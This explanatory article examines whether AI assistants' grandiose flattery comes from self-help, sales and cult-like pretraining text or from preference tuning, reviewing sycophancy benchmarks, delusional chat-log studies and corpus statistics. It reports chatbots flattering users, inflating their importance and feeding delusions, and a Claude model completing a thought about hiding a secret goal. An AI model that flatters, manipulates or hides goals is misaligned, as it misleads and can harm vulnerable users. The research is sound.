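# Self-help, sales and cult-like text in pretraining, and how AI assistants flatter and persuade

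## The behaviour, the genres and the stages of training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The assistants often flatter their users. In extreme cases, an assistant tells users that they are exceptional and that their ideas will go down in history. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the answers had become too flattering, but assistants had flattered users before the update and continued to do so after it was withdrawn.

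There are two competing explanations for the behaviour. The first is that it comes from the large body of text from which a model initially learns language. That text includes self-help books, motivational talks, recruitment pitches for multi-level marketing (sales schemes whose members earn money by signing up further members) and the literature of cult-like groups. These genres persuade largely by praising the reader and promising transformation, and a model trained on a lot of them might reproduce their style in its answers. The second is that the behaviour comes from later training, when developers train the model on sample answers and reward the answers people like best.

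### Grandiose validation

In an invented example, a woman who runs a small bakery asks an assistant about her plan to text regular customers when yesterday's bread goes to half price. The assistant replies that she has done far more than find a way to sell old bread, and that she has uncovered a new economics of waste, a once-in-a-generation insight that very few minds could have had.

The plan is sensible, and plenty of shops already do something like it. A polite reply would have called it a good idea and perhaps reminded her to get the customers' consent. Even a gushing reply with exclamation marks could have avoided any claim about her place in history. In the invented reply, the assistant claims that her idea is a new economics and that she has a rare mind. She had claimed neither, and nothing in her message supports either.

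Grandiose validation is praise that inflates the importance of the user or the user's idea beyond what the evidence warrants. If someone has settled a famous open problem, calling the result historic does not inflate it, so anyone judging the behaviour has to know something about the idea as well as the tone.

### What researchers usually measure

Most research on flattery in language models uses the term "sycophancy" for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or useful advice. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the behaviour concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it is open or implicit. Forty-four papers dealt with models openly giving in to users on checkable claims, and 30 with models openly agreeing with users on matters of opinion. Only 12 dealt with open praise of the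 user's abilities, character or work, the category that includes most grandiose validation.

The most common test puts a mistake in the prompt. For example, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and the researcher counts how often the model accepts the mistake. In a similar test, the model answers correctly and the user then objects, to see whether the model gives way. This test is hard to score because a good assistant should change its answer when the objection is sound. Sinha (2026) found in *SycoBench-600* that a model's willingness to change its answer does not by itself imply that it does so selectively. Other tests measure agreement with the user's opinions. The prompt might mention the user's politics, and the researcher checks whether the model's policy advice shifts to match.

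All of these tests require the user to hold a position that the model can adopt. The baker held no position on whether her text messages were a new economics, so a test for deference would have had nothing to measure. The overlap is larger when a user is already convinced of a breakthrough and asks for confirmation. Even then, the tests record only whether the model agreed, not whether it added a comparison to Einstein.

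Social sycophancy comes closer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark (a standard test set with a scoring rule) on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. A reply can protect face by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. The benchmark scores four ways of doing so:

- Validation: the reply endorses the user's feelings or perspective.
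- Indirectness: the reply hedges where clear advice was in order.
- Framing: the reply accepts a doubtful premise without probing it.
- Moral sycophancy: the reply takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that happens to be.

For the first three, another language model marks each reply 1 or 0, and the score is the average gap between the assistant and human respondents on the same prompts:

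S = (1/N) Σ (s_model − s_human)

A score of zero means the assistant affirms as often as people do. To measure moral sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who behaved badly, had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's side, and counted how often a model cleared both parties of blame. Across 11 models, this happened in 48 percent of pairs. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, models validated the user in 72 percent of replies (22 percent for people), were indirect in 84 percent (21 percent for people), and accepted the user's framing in 88 percent (60 percent for people).

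Those gaps are large, but very little of the behaviour they measure is grandiose. A typical validating reply assures the user that being upset is understandable. The framing measure is relevant when the user has already announced a discovery, and moral sycophancy has little to do with grandiosity. Indirectness is nearly the opposite of grandiose validation, which is very confident. An assistant could therefore score badly on ELEPHANT without ever giving grandiose praise.

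Scores on one kind of sycophancy also don't predict scores on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Much of the evidence on the origins of sycophancy is about deference, so it may not apply to grandiose validation.

### The logs of delusional conversations

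The closest existing measure comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some of the histories were collected through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the logs record the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

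The team drew up 28 codes, which are labels that either apply to a message or don't. Eighteen are for the chatbot's messages and ten for the user's. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then scored how well each message matched the codes, on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. Six codes make up the sycophancy group. One of these, "grand significance", applies when the chatbot claims that the user or the ideas in the chat have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. Its definition excludes "ordinary encouragement, compliments, and statements of usefulness or novelty", which is nearly the same distinction as the one between the polite and grandiose answers to the baker.

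Averaged over participants, 65.0 percent of chatbot messages offered positive affirmation, 37.5 percent ascribed grand significance, 36.3 percent restated what the user had said, and 3.6 percent claimed that other people admired the user or would do so. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Another compared a user to Einstein for a supposed method of faster-than-light travel. Moore and colleagues describe a recurring sequence in which the chatbot rephrases the user's remark, extends it, and then declares the extended version important. The chatbot often adds the inflated claim itself, as it did with the baker.

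The 37.5 percent figure needs a good deal of caution. When human raters checked 20 messages for this code, the model had flagged 13, and a majority of the raters upheld only four of those flags. If that ratio held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 12 percent, but 20 messages are too few to establish this, and the raters agreed with one another on this code only slightly more often than chance. For positive affirmation, they upheld 15 of 18 flags. The sample is also far from typical, since everyone in it came forward because something had gone wrong.

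Evidence from wider use is consistent with this, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 7,200 real conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality. In some, users presented themselves as prophets or chosen ones, and the assistant emphatically agreed. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of distortion, and outright fabrication was rare.

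In a follow-up, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured grandiosity separately from ordinary warmth. They replayed excerpts from 18 of these users' histories to newer and older models, let each model write the next reply, and had GPT-5.1 score the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, with the chatbots' original replies for comparison.

| Model | Positive affirmation | Grand significance |
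|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 45.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 |

The levels are high because the researchers picked excerpts in which the behaviour was already present, and the two columns use different sets of excerpts. The scoring also relies on the weak "grand significance" label. Still, the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is hard to attribute to noise. Affirmation fell by less than a third, while grand significance fell by about 85 percent. A model can evidently stay encouraging while it mostly stops telling people they are making history. We can't tell from the comparison which part of training made the difference, because OpenAI may have changed any part between the two models.

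### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model processes a huge corpus of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually followed more probable. Nobody labels the text as good or bad, so the model is trained to predict sales pitches in the same way as chemistry textbooks. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives the opening of a motivational seminar, it produces more of the seminar. Nearly all of the self-help and recruitment text that a model is trained on is in the pretraining data.

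Midtraining is the last part of pretraining. The training task stays the same, but the developer switches to a smaller, more carefully selected mix of text, often heavy in mathematics, code and reference works. Some developers also include questions with answers, or conversations. A base model trained on such a mix may already have seen a fair amount of assistant-style writing, which makes it harder to treat base models as untouched by assistant training.

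Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. The training data are example prompts paired with the replies an assistant should give, written by people or other language models. As the model learns to predict those replies, it picks up the writers' manner as well as the content, including the manner of an older chatbot if one wrote them.

In preference tuning, a human or machine rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Raters' choices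 reflect their own tastes. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that a chatbot may learn to validate users because validation feels good to the people scoring it, whether or not it serves anyone in the long run.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the rater with a program. The model trains on problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests to pass. It makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The reward doesn't depend on the prose around the answer, so it neither encourages nor discourages flattery directly.

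### Directions in a model's activations

Some of the evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each piece of text as the model reads and writes. A direction is a pattern in which some of these numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. A researcher can find a direction for flattery by running the model on many flattering replies and many plain ones, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Researchers call a direction that corresponds to a character trait a persona vector.

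Steering adds the pattern back while the model writes, without retraining it. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is the direction, the researcher replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Too large a value in either direction tends to produce garbled text.

The method can be quite selective. Cheng and colleagues tested versions of Meta's Llama models whose activations other researchers had shifted towards truthfulness. On requests for advice, the larger model's excess validation dropped from 0.56 to 0.18, but its acceptance of the user's framing barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.28. Ye and colleagues also cite Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement and praise have separate representations and that researchers could increase one without the other. This is another reason to distinguish grandiose validation from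 deference. However, a direction found in a finished assistant does not show which stage of training produced it.

### The hypothesis as a counterfactual

With the stages laid out, the pretraining explanation becomes a claim about an experiment. Build one assistant in the usual way. Build a second from the same corpus with the affirmation-heavy genres taken out, and put it through the same later training. Would the second inflate its users less? Write D for the pretraining corpus, A for the affirmation-heavy text in it, T for all the later training, and G for the rate of grandiose validation in the finished assistant. The hypothesis is that

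G(D, T) > G(D without A, T)

and the size of the gap says how much these genres matter.

Keeping T "the same" takes some care, because in most preference tuning the raters compare answers that the model wrote. A model that had never read a recruitment pitch might give them fewer grandiose answers to choose from, and identical raters following identical instructions would then teach it something different. The natural reading of "the same" is that the prompts, raters and method stay fixed while the model's answers vary. On that reading both explanations can be right, since pretraining might make the voice available and likely, and preference tuning might then select it. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 specialists, and 88.7 percent agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, though the question was about sycophancy in general.

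The setting in which people use the assistant has to stay fixed too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same models through their chat interfaces and their APIs, so the difference in its title cannot come from pretraining text. The conversation also matters. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with varying degrees of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Across 300 simulated conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. Similarly, a model with no particular leaning towards prophetic language may use it when the user does.

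It is also unclear which genres belong in A. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT told a user named Brooks that his mathematical framework could crack industry-standard encryption and that he must urgently warn people. The paper identifies this as the plot of a techno-thriller, in which a gifted hero has to save the world. If that reading is right, an assistant could pick up grandiosity from fiction, and removing every self-help book from the pretraining data would not remove the source. The general pretraining explanation could still be right, but the version about self-help, sales and cult-like text would be wrong.

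The hypothesis concerns what an assistant does unasked. It is easy to confuse with a much weaker claim, that a model could not produce this grandiose voice if it had never read anything like it. The weaker claim is plausible because models learn their styles from text, though a model might assemble something similar from book blurbs and award speeches. A model can write like a pirate because it has read pirate stories, but it does not use that voice to answer a baker's ordinary question. Showing that the grandiose voice exists in the pretraining corpus, or that a base model can imitate it on request, therefore does not explain why an assistant would use it with someone who only asked about day-old bread.

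## How self-help, sales and cult-like texts persuade, and how much of them models read

A researcher must be able to recognise affirmation-heavy text before removing it from a corpus. Self-help books, multi-level-marketing pitches and the literature of cult-like groups share a few persuasive techniques, but plenty of harmless writing uses them too. The labels available for large corpora also cover much broader categories than these genres.

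### The persuasive moves

The simplest persuasive technique is to address the reader directly. *Values that stories in self-improvement books promote* analyses 36 stories from four books, looking at grammar such as the pronoun "you" and questions. The stories illustrate advice and present people as free to improve their lives and responsible for doing so, which means a reader who accepts this view also accepts that it is up to them to act.

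Direct address makes it easy to praise people without knowing anything about them. For decades, the cosmetics company L'Oréal told everyone who saw its advertisements that they were worth it. Similarly, a self-help author who promises every reader that "you already have greatness inside you" has never met them, so the praise can't be based on evidence about them.

In *Extremist Capitalism*, Mooney (2017) argues that narrative, repetition and assertion all help get-rich books, a staple of self-help, persuade readers. The narrative may be a testimonial, in which someone was poor, adopted the method and is now rich. Readers can't check the story, and they don't hear from the people who adopted the method and stayed poor. Repetition helps because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Assertion means stating a claim flatly, without an argument that a reader could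 challenge.

All the books in Mooney's study invite readers to use the power of positive thinking, an idea with religious roots. Between about 1880 and 1910, writers in the "New Thought" and "mind cure" movements promised perfect health and happiness to readers who learned to make their thoughts mirror God's intentions. If thoughts produce results, doubt produces failure, so the method is never at fault and anyone who tries it without success must not have believed in it enough.

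Cult-like texts often add a story of destiny or awakening. They tell the reader that their restlessness is a sign, that most other people are asleep, and that finding the group was no accident. The group's vocabulary also has judgments built into it. A member who has learned to call outsiders "asleep" and questions "resistance" needs some effort even to put an objection into words. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had gone through Chinese thought reform in the 1950s, called this "loading the language".

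Self-help, sales and cult-like texts all create urgency, which leaves the reader less time to ask a sensible friend for advice. For example, a seminar discount expires at midnight, a recruiter has two places left on the team, or a prophecy has a date.

### How the genres differ

Self-help writers need nothing more from their readers after the sale, and many of their books are quite mild. Koay's *Persuasion in Self-improvement Books* compares the genre's language with that of academic text, conversation and news. In 20 chapters, each from a different book, the writers persuaded by setting out a problem and its solution, linking their points clearly, and using tentative language. A model that imitated those chapters would hedge a good deal, unlike the assistant that praised the baker.

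A multi-level-marketing recruiter needs the reader to pay to join and then to recruit others. The recruiter praises the reader's earning power and leadership, offers testimonials about income, and calls friends who object "negative people". Cult-like groups want lasting allegiance. They may start with lavish affection and later make it depend on obedience. They attribute greatness first to the leader or the doctrine, and then to the member.

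In all three genres, greatness is usually something the reader can achieve in the future through the book, the business or the group. The assistant in the bakery example had nothing to sell, and it said the baker had already achieved greatness. The closest match in these genres is text that calls the reader "chosen" or "awakened". Much ordinary self-help is different because it depends on the reader having something to fix.

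Ordinary encouragement and therapy writing share many of these moves. The lines in this table are invented.

| Move | Pitch or cult-like text | Encouragement or therapy writing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct address | "You're not like the people you work with." | "You mentioned that mornings are hardest." |
| Praise before evidence | "I can already tell you're a leader." | "I'm sure you'll be fine tomorrow." |
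| Testimonial | "Dana quit her job after four months." | "Other clients have found a diary useful." |
| Destiny | "You found this page for a reason." | (rare) |
| Urgency | "Enrolment closes tonight." | "See a doctor today if it gets worse." |
| Loaded language | "Your friends are still asleep." | "That sounds like a boundary issue." |
| Doubt as weakness | "That's your fear talking." | "That's the anxiety talking." |

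The last row is nearly identical on both sides, but the next step differs. A cognitive therapist would ask the client to test the anxious thought against the evidence, while a recruiter would treat the wish for evidence as part of the problem. That step may come several pages later or in another conversation, so someone labelling a single web page may not be able to tell the therapist's text from the recruiter's.

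### How assistants' prose compares

The reply to the baker uses direct address and praise before evidence, and "once-in-a-generation" comes close to a claim of destiny. It has no testimonial or deadline, but some real conversations contain similar elements. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had to warn people urgently. In the delusional logs, chatbots occasionally told users that other people admired them, which is a little like a testimonial.

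For a broader comparison, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, set seven tuned models against human writers in five registers. A register is a variety of text that goes with a particular situation and purpose. Theirs were conversation, academic introductions, wikiHow instructions, short fiction and BBC news. The researchers gave each model a description of the situation behind a human text, had it write its own version, and counted 67 grammatical features in both. They then compared the two collections using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

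MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If the collections are alike, texts resemble each other as much across collections as within them, so the result is close to zero. Two samples of 600 human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025, and every model differed from human writing by more than that in every register.

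One of the summary scores relates directly to persuasion and rises with words such as "must", "should" and "will", and with "if" clauses. Human writers tended to score higher than the models on wikiHow instructions and fiction, so the models were less pushy in this grammatical sense. But the score doesn't count praise, so a reply that flatters the user could still score low.

Sales copy and self-help were not among the five registers, so these results can't show whether an assistant's prose is closer to a recruitment pitch than to an encyclopedia. The general tendencies suggest it is closer to the encyclopedia. The models used longer words than people did and, with few exceptions, more adjectives before nouns and more abstract nouns formed from verbs. The conversations they wrote were less involved and more informational than real ones.

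Nieth and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning itself affects a model's style. Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3, tuned on more than 10 million. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. If they are right, though, an assistant could have a style that doesn't match any genre in its pretraining data.

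### Facts or affirmation

Research on political persuasion suggests that facts make AI assistants persuasive, whereas we might expect them to rely on warmth and praise if they had learned from recruiters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a prompt that told the model to use facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.60 percentage points, 27 percent more than a basic prompt, and did better than prompts built on other psychological strategies. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

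*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders, and that humans who made more claims were also more persuasive. When the researchers constrained the AI, participants thought it had contributed less information, while their impressions of its empathy and their enjoyment of the conversation changed less.

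A checkable claim can be false, and conversations with more claims may also differ in other ways. The bigger limitation here is that the participants were discussing politics with a model that was trying to persuade them. The baker was not resisting anything, and people may need far fewer facts to accept that they are brilliant than to change their minds about a policy. The two studies give good reason to doubt that AI persuasion in general depends on a recruiter's tricks, but they don't measure how well praise persuades people about themselves.

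### Why resemblance does not show descent

Even if assistants' praise did read exactly like a recruitment pitch, assistants might not have learned it from pitches. Recruiters use such praise because listeners respond to it, and raters may respond in the same way. Preference tuning could therefore produce the same kind of praise even if the corpus contained no pitches. The two styles could also have a common source, such as sermons or graduation speeches.

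Assistants can also influence the corpus. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) explains that one widely used filter for web data, DCLM-fasttext, favours pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations. A model trained on those pages may sound like the corpus because the pages were selected for their resemblance to an assistant's writing. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also used assistants to write self-help books and sales pages, so newer corpora contain pitches in an assistant's voice. For this reason, Nieth and colleagues used only human texts from before that date.

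Scholars identify which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes can easily get the same word right independently. Telling someone that they are brilliant is likewise too common to identify a source. If an assistant told the baker, unprompted, to raise her vibration and cut off her energy vampires, that would be much stronger evidence that its words came from self-help text. Even then, the unusual phrases would show only where the vocabulary came from.

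### How much of this text is in the corpora

Linguists have a scheme for sorting web pages by register, with nine main classes and 25 narrower ones. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues applied it to the English part of HPLT v2, a large public collection of web text, after removing near-duplicate pages. A language model fine-tuned on hand-labelled pages assigns the labels, and a page can have several or none. The table gives their counts in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, which average slightly less than a word. The last column gives the share of documents with only that label in a more heavily cleaned version of the collection. Those figures come from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection.

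| Register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) | Documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 27.1 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 18.1 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 10.8 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 | 5.4 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 6.5 |
| Machine translation | Machine translation | 306 | 3.3 |
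| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 1.8 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 0.2 |
| Lyrical | Lyrics, poems | 20 | 0.5 |

A further 23.6 percent of documents had more than one label and 2.5 percent had none.

The 421 billion tokens of informational persuasion and the 416 billion of opinion don't add up to a reliable upper limit on affirmation-heavy text, because the total includes much unrelated text and misses some that is relevant. Most informational persuasion is presumably ordinary commerce, and most opinion has nothing to do with awakening. Relevant text may also fall into other categories. A five-step morning routine could count as how-to, a conversion story as narrative, and a motivational talk as spoken. The figures are also hard to add up because Myntti and colleagues give 781 billion tokens for "description", which is more than they give for its parent class, informational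 description.

The labels are also rough. The classifier has an F1 score of 77 percent, a measure that combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. Shares also differ between corpora. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) reports that informational persuasion is relatively rare in CORE, a hand-labelled sample of the English web. Finer classes would help, but they are harder to apply because web registers lack sharp boundaries. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) notes that closely related registers become harder to distinguish as their definitions become more specific.

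Wettig and colleagues sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus by 24 topics and, separately, by 24 formats. They had a large language model label pages, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident, the small one chose the same topic 93.5 percent of the time and the same format 91.8 percent of the time. Self-help has no category of its own. Spirituality comes under religion (4.8 percent of the corpus), wellness and mental health under health (6.5 percent), personal finance and marketing under finance and business (7.5 percent), and relationships under social life (4.8 percent).

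Combining the topic and format labels gives 576 narrower categories. Topic and format are close to independent on average, so multiplying their shares gives a rough size for each category. Product pages make up 11.5 percent of the corpus, and product pages about religion and spirituality would make up around 0.55 percent of it. That category would include sign-up pages for awakening courses, but also pages selling Bibles and scented candles.

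Library classifications of books have the same problem. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a 242-billion-token collection from Harvard Library, groups philosophy, psychology and religion in one top-level subject class, with theosophy alongside logic and Christianity. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens of web text in more detail, with three-digit subject codes compatible with the Dewey system. Dewey places much of self-help at 158, applied psychology, so counting pages with that code would be a sensible start. Multi-level marketing would be harder to isolate, because at three digits it falls under general management.

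### What quality filters keep

Developers usually score web pages for quality and train only on the highest-scoring ones, which changes the mix of genres even when nobody intends it to. Wettig and colleagues measured this effect for two filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to GPT-4 conversations. Each selected about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. The table gives each category's percentage of the text before and after filtering.

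| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Religion and spirituality | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Both filters cut product pages by well over half, so filtered training data contains a much smaller share of sales copy than the raw web. Developers have little reason to want that copy back, since models trained only on informational persuasion do poorly on standard benchmarks. The share of text on religion and spirituality rises under both filters, though the extra text could be church history as easily as prophecy. The share of creative writing nearly triples under DCLM-fasttext, which would matter if assistants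 learned their grandiosity from fiction such as thrillers.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the roles that individual owners claimed, and ran ten common filters on another page from each site. One filter, a set of rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, discards pages that are very short or repetitive, or that contain fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". It removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages overall and 42 percent of jewellery designers', but only 16 percent of hypnotherapists' and 17 percent of executive coaches'. Coaches tend to write in full sentences, and none of the rules measure tone.

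Other filters had similar side effects. CLD3, a program for detecting English, gave unusually high scores to psychics and life coaches. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring pages, around 11 percent of the total, they kept 23 percent of psychics' pages and 22 percent (3,385) of life coaches'. The dataset therefore has roughly 15,000 life coaches among its 2.6 million individuals, or about 0.6 percent. This suggests that identifiable parts of these genres are rare, though the figure isn't an estimate for the whole web, and a life coach's site may be written in a sober style.

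### Why a rare genre is hard to count

Half a percent may sound negligible, but half a percent of a trillion tokens is five billion, about the length of 50,000 books. Finding those tokens is the difficulty. Suppose that a genre makes up 0.5 percent of documents, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of it while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everything else. In a million documents, 5,000 belong to the genre and the classifier catches 4,750 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the other 995,000, which is 19,900 documents. The share of flagged documents that really belong to the genre is

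4,750 / (4,750 + 19,900) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percent. A researcher who simply counted the flags would put the genre at nearly 2.5 percent of the corpus, five times its true size. A researcher who deleted the flagged documents would mostly delete something else.

The count can be corrected if the error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

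With the figures above, this gives back 0.5 percent. But if the researcher believes the false-positive rate is 2.2 percent when it is 2 percent, the estimate drops to 0.29 percent. Measuring an error rate that precisely takes thousands of hand-checked pages, and the people checking them have to agree on what belongs in a category such as cult-like text.

A researcher can't use the corrected count to decide which documents to delete. For half of the flagged pages to belong to the genre, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.5 percent. A second classifier could recheck the flagged pages. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 92 percent of the pages flagged twice would belong to the genre. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both classifiers will tend to wrongly flag harmless texts that use the genre's techniques,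 such as therapists' blogs and teachers' pep talks.

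## The case that assistants inherit the style from pretraining

A model can learn to write in a genre that is rare in its training corpus. People who think assistants inherit their style from pretraining argue that a base model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, including rare ones, and that later training selects one of them to answer users. If that speaker resembles a motivational coach, the assistant will tend to talk like one.

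### A cast of characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and credit the idea to several earlier writers. They argue that a model trained to predict enough text learns to simulate the people who appear in it. To continue a quarrel on a forum, the model has to keep track of who is angry and who knows the subject. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it has to work out what David would do. Marks and colleagues call the simulated characters, including fictional people and robots, personas.

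Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning then turn one persona into the assistant. The formal version of *the persona selection model* describes pretraining as teaching a distribution over personas, which means a range of possible characters with a probability for each. Every later training example is evidence about which character is speaking. It raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. In its simplest form this is Bayes' rule:

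P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, c)

Here c is a character, P(c) is its probability after pretraining, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would answer prompt x with reply y. Marks and colleagues think the exact rule is probably too strict a description of real training, but they use the same reasoning informally.

One consequence is that a model trained to show one trait can also pick up others that accompany it in the corpus. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to use archaic names for birds. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes answered as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying there were 38 American states. The training examples were only about birds, but the people who used those names in the corpus lived in that period, and the model picked up their other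 traits along with the vocabulary.

Flattery could spread in the same way. A developer who rewards warm, encouraging answers may want only warmth. But if the warm, encouraging advisers in the corpus also tend to tell strangers that they are destined for greatness, this training would make the assistant more likely to do so too. This is an inference from the theory, and it is probably the most plausible way self-help text could affect an assistant. Even if the genre made up a small part of the corpus, it would matter because it combines kindness with grandiosity.

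### How much the size of the genre would matter

Under the formula, how much an assistant flatters need not be proportional to the amount of flattering text in its corpus. Suppose that, after pretraining, a gushing motivational speaker is 99 times less probable than a measured adviser, and that the speaker is twice as likely as the adviser to produce each example in later training. Seven examples multiply the speaker's odds by 2⁷, or 128, which makes the speaker more probable than the adviser. If the speaker had started out ten times rarer, ten examples would have been enough. Developers use many thousands of examples, so even a large difference in the starting odds could disappear quickly.

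The starting odds do matter when later training doesn't affect the choice between characters. Two characters might both answer questions about recipes and spreadsheets in a friendly way, while one of them also calls every small idea historic. If the training examples contain only recipes and spreadsheets, they fit both characters equally well, and the relative odds stay as they were after pretraining. The difference would appear only when someone like the baker described an idea. A developer could remove that difference by adding a few hundred modest business ideas with modest answers to the training examples.

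Even then, the starting odds would depend on how often people in the corpus who answer similar questions also flatter the person asking, not simply on the genre's share of the corpus. A model's output depends on context, and a question followed by an answer looks more like a help forum than a self-help seminar. Counting self-help pages therefore doesn't measure those odds.

### Signs that assistants reuse characters

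Some of the best evidence for the theory is behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. A machine that destroys the world by making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the detail almost certainly comes from that writing. In another case, a Claude model running a vending-machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. These details are specific enough to point to a source, which an assistant's praise for a user is not.

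Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a pattern of activations in a Claude model that was strong when the model processed text in which people were sycophantic. Steering the model with this pattern made the assistant sycophantic too. This is hard to explain if developers had created the assistant's flattery independently of the flatterers in its training text. Perez and colleagues (2022) also reported that pretrained models already tended to repeat a user's views.

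Marks and colleagues caution that the published examples could overstate how much assistants reuse from pretraining, because patterns learned then may be easier for researchers to interpret than patterns acquired later. They also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. They discuss the possibility that later training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to try out characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted attention. Such a model could play a prophet it learned from pretraining text for reasons that came entirely from later training.

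Some of the warmth is also deliberate. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, the company trains Claude to chat conversationally and respond warmly. The theory therefore has to explain why warmth would turn into grandiosity, rather than the warmth itself.

### Which characters the assistant resembles

If the assistant is one character among many, it should be possible to find the characters closest to it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three tuned models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Jack Lindsey co-wrote both this study and the persona selection paper, so the two are not independent.

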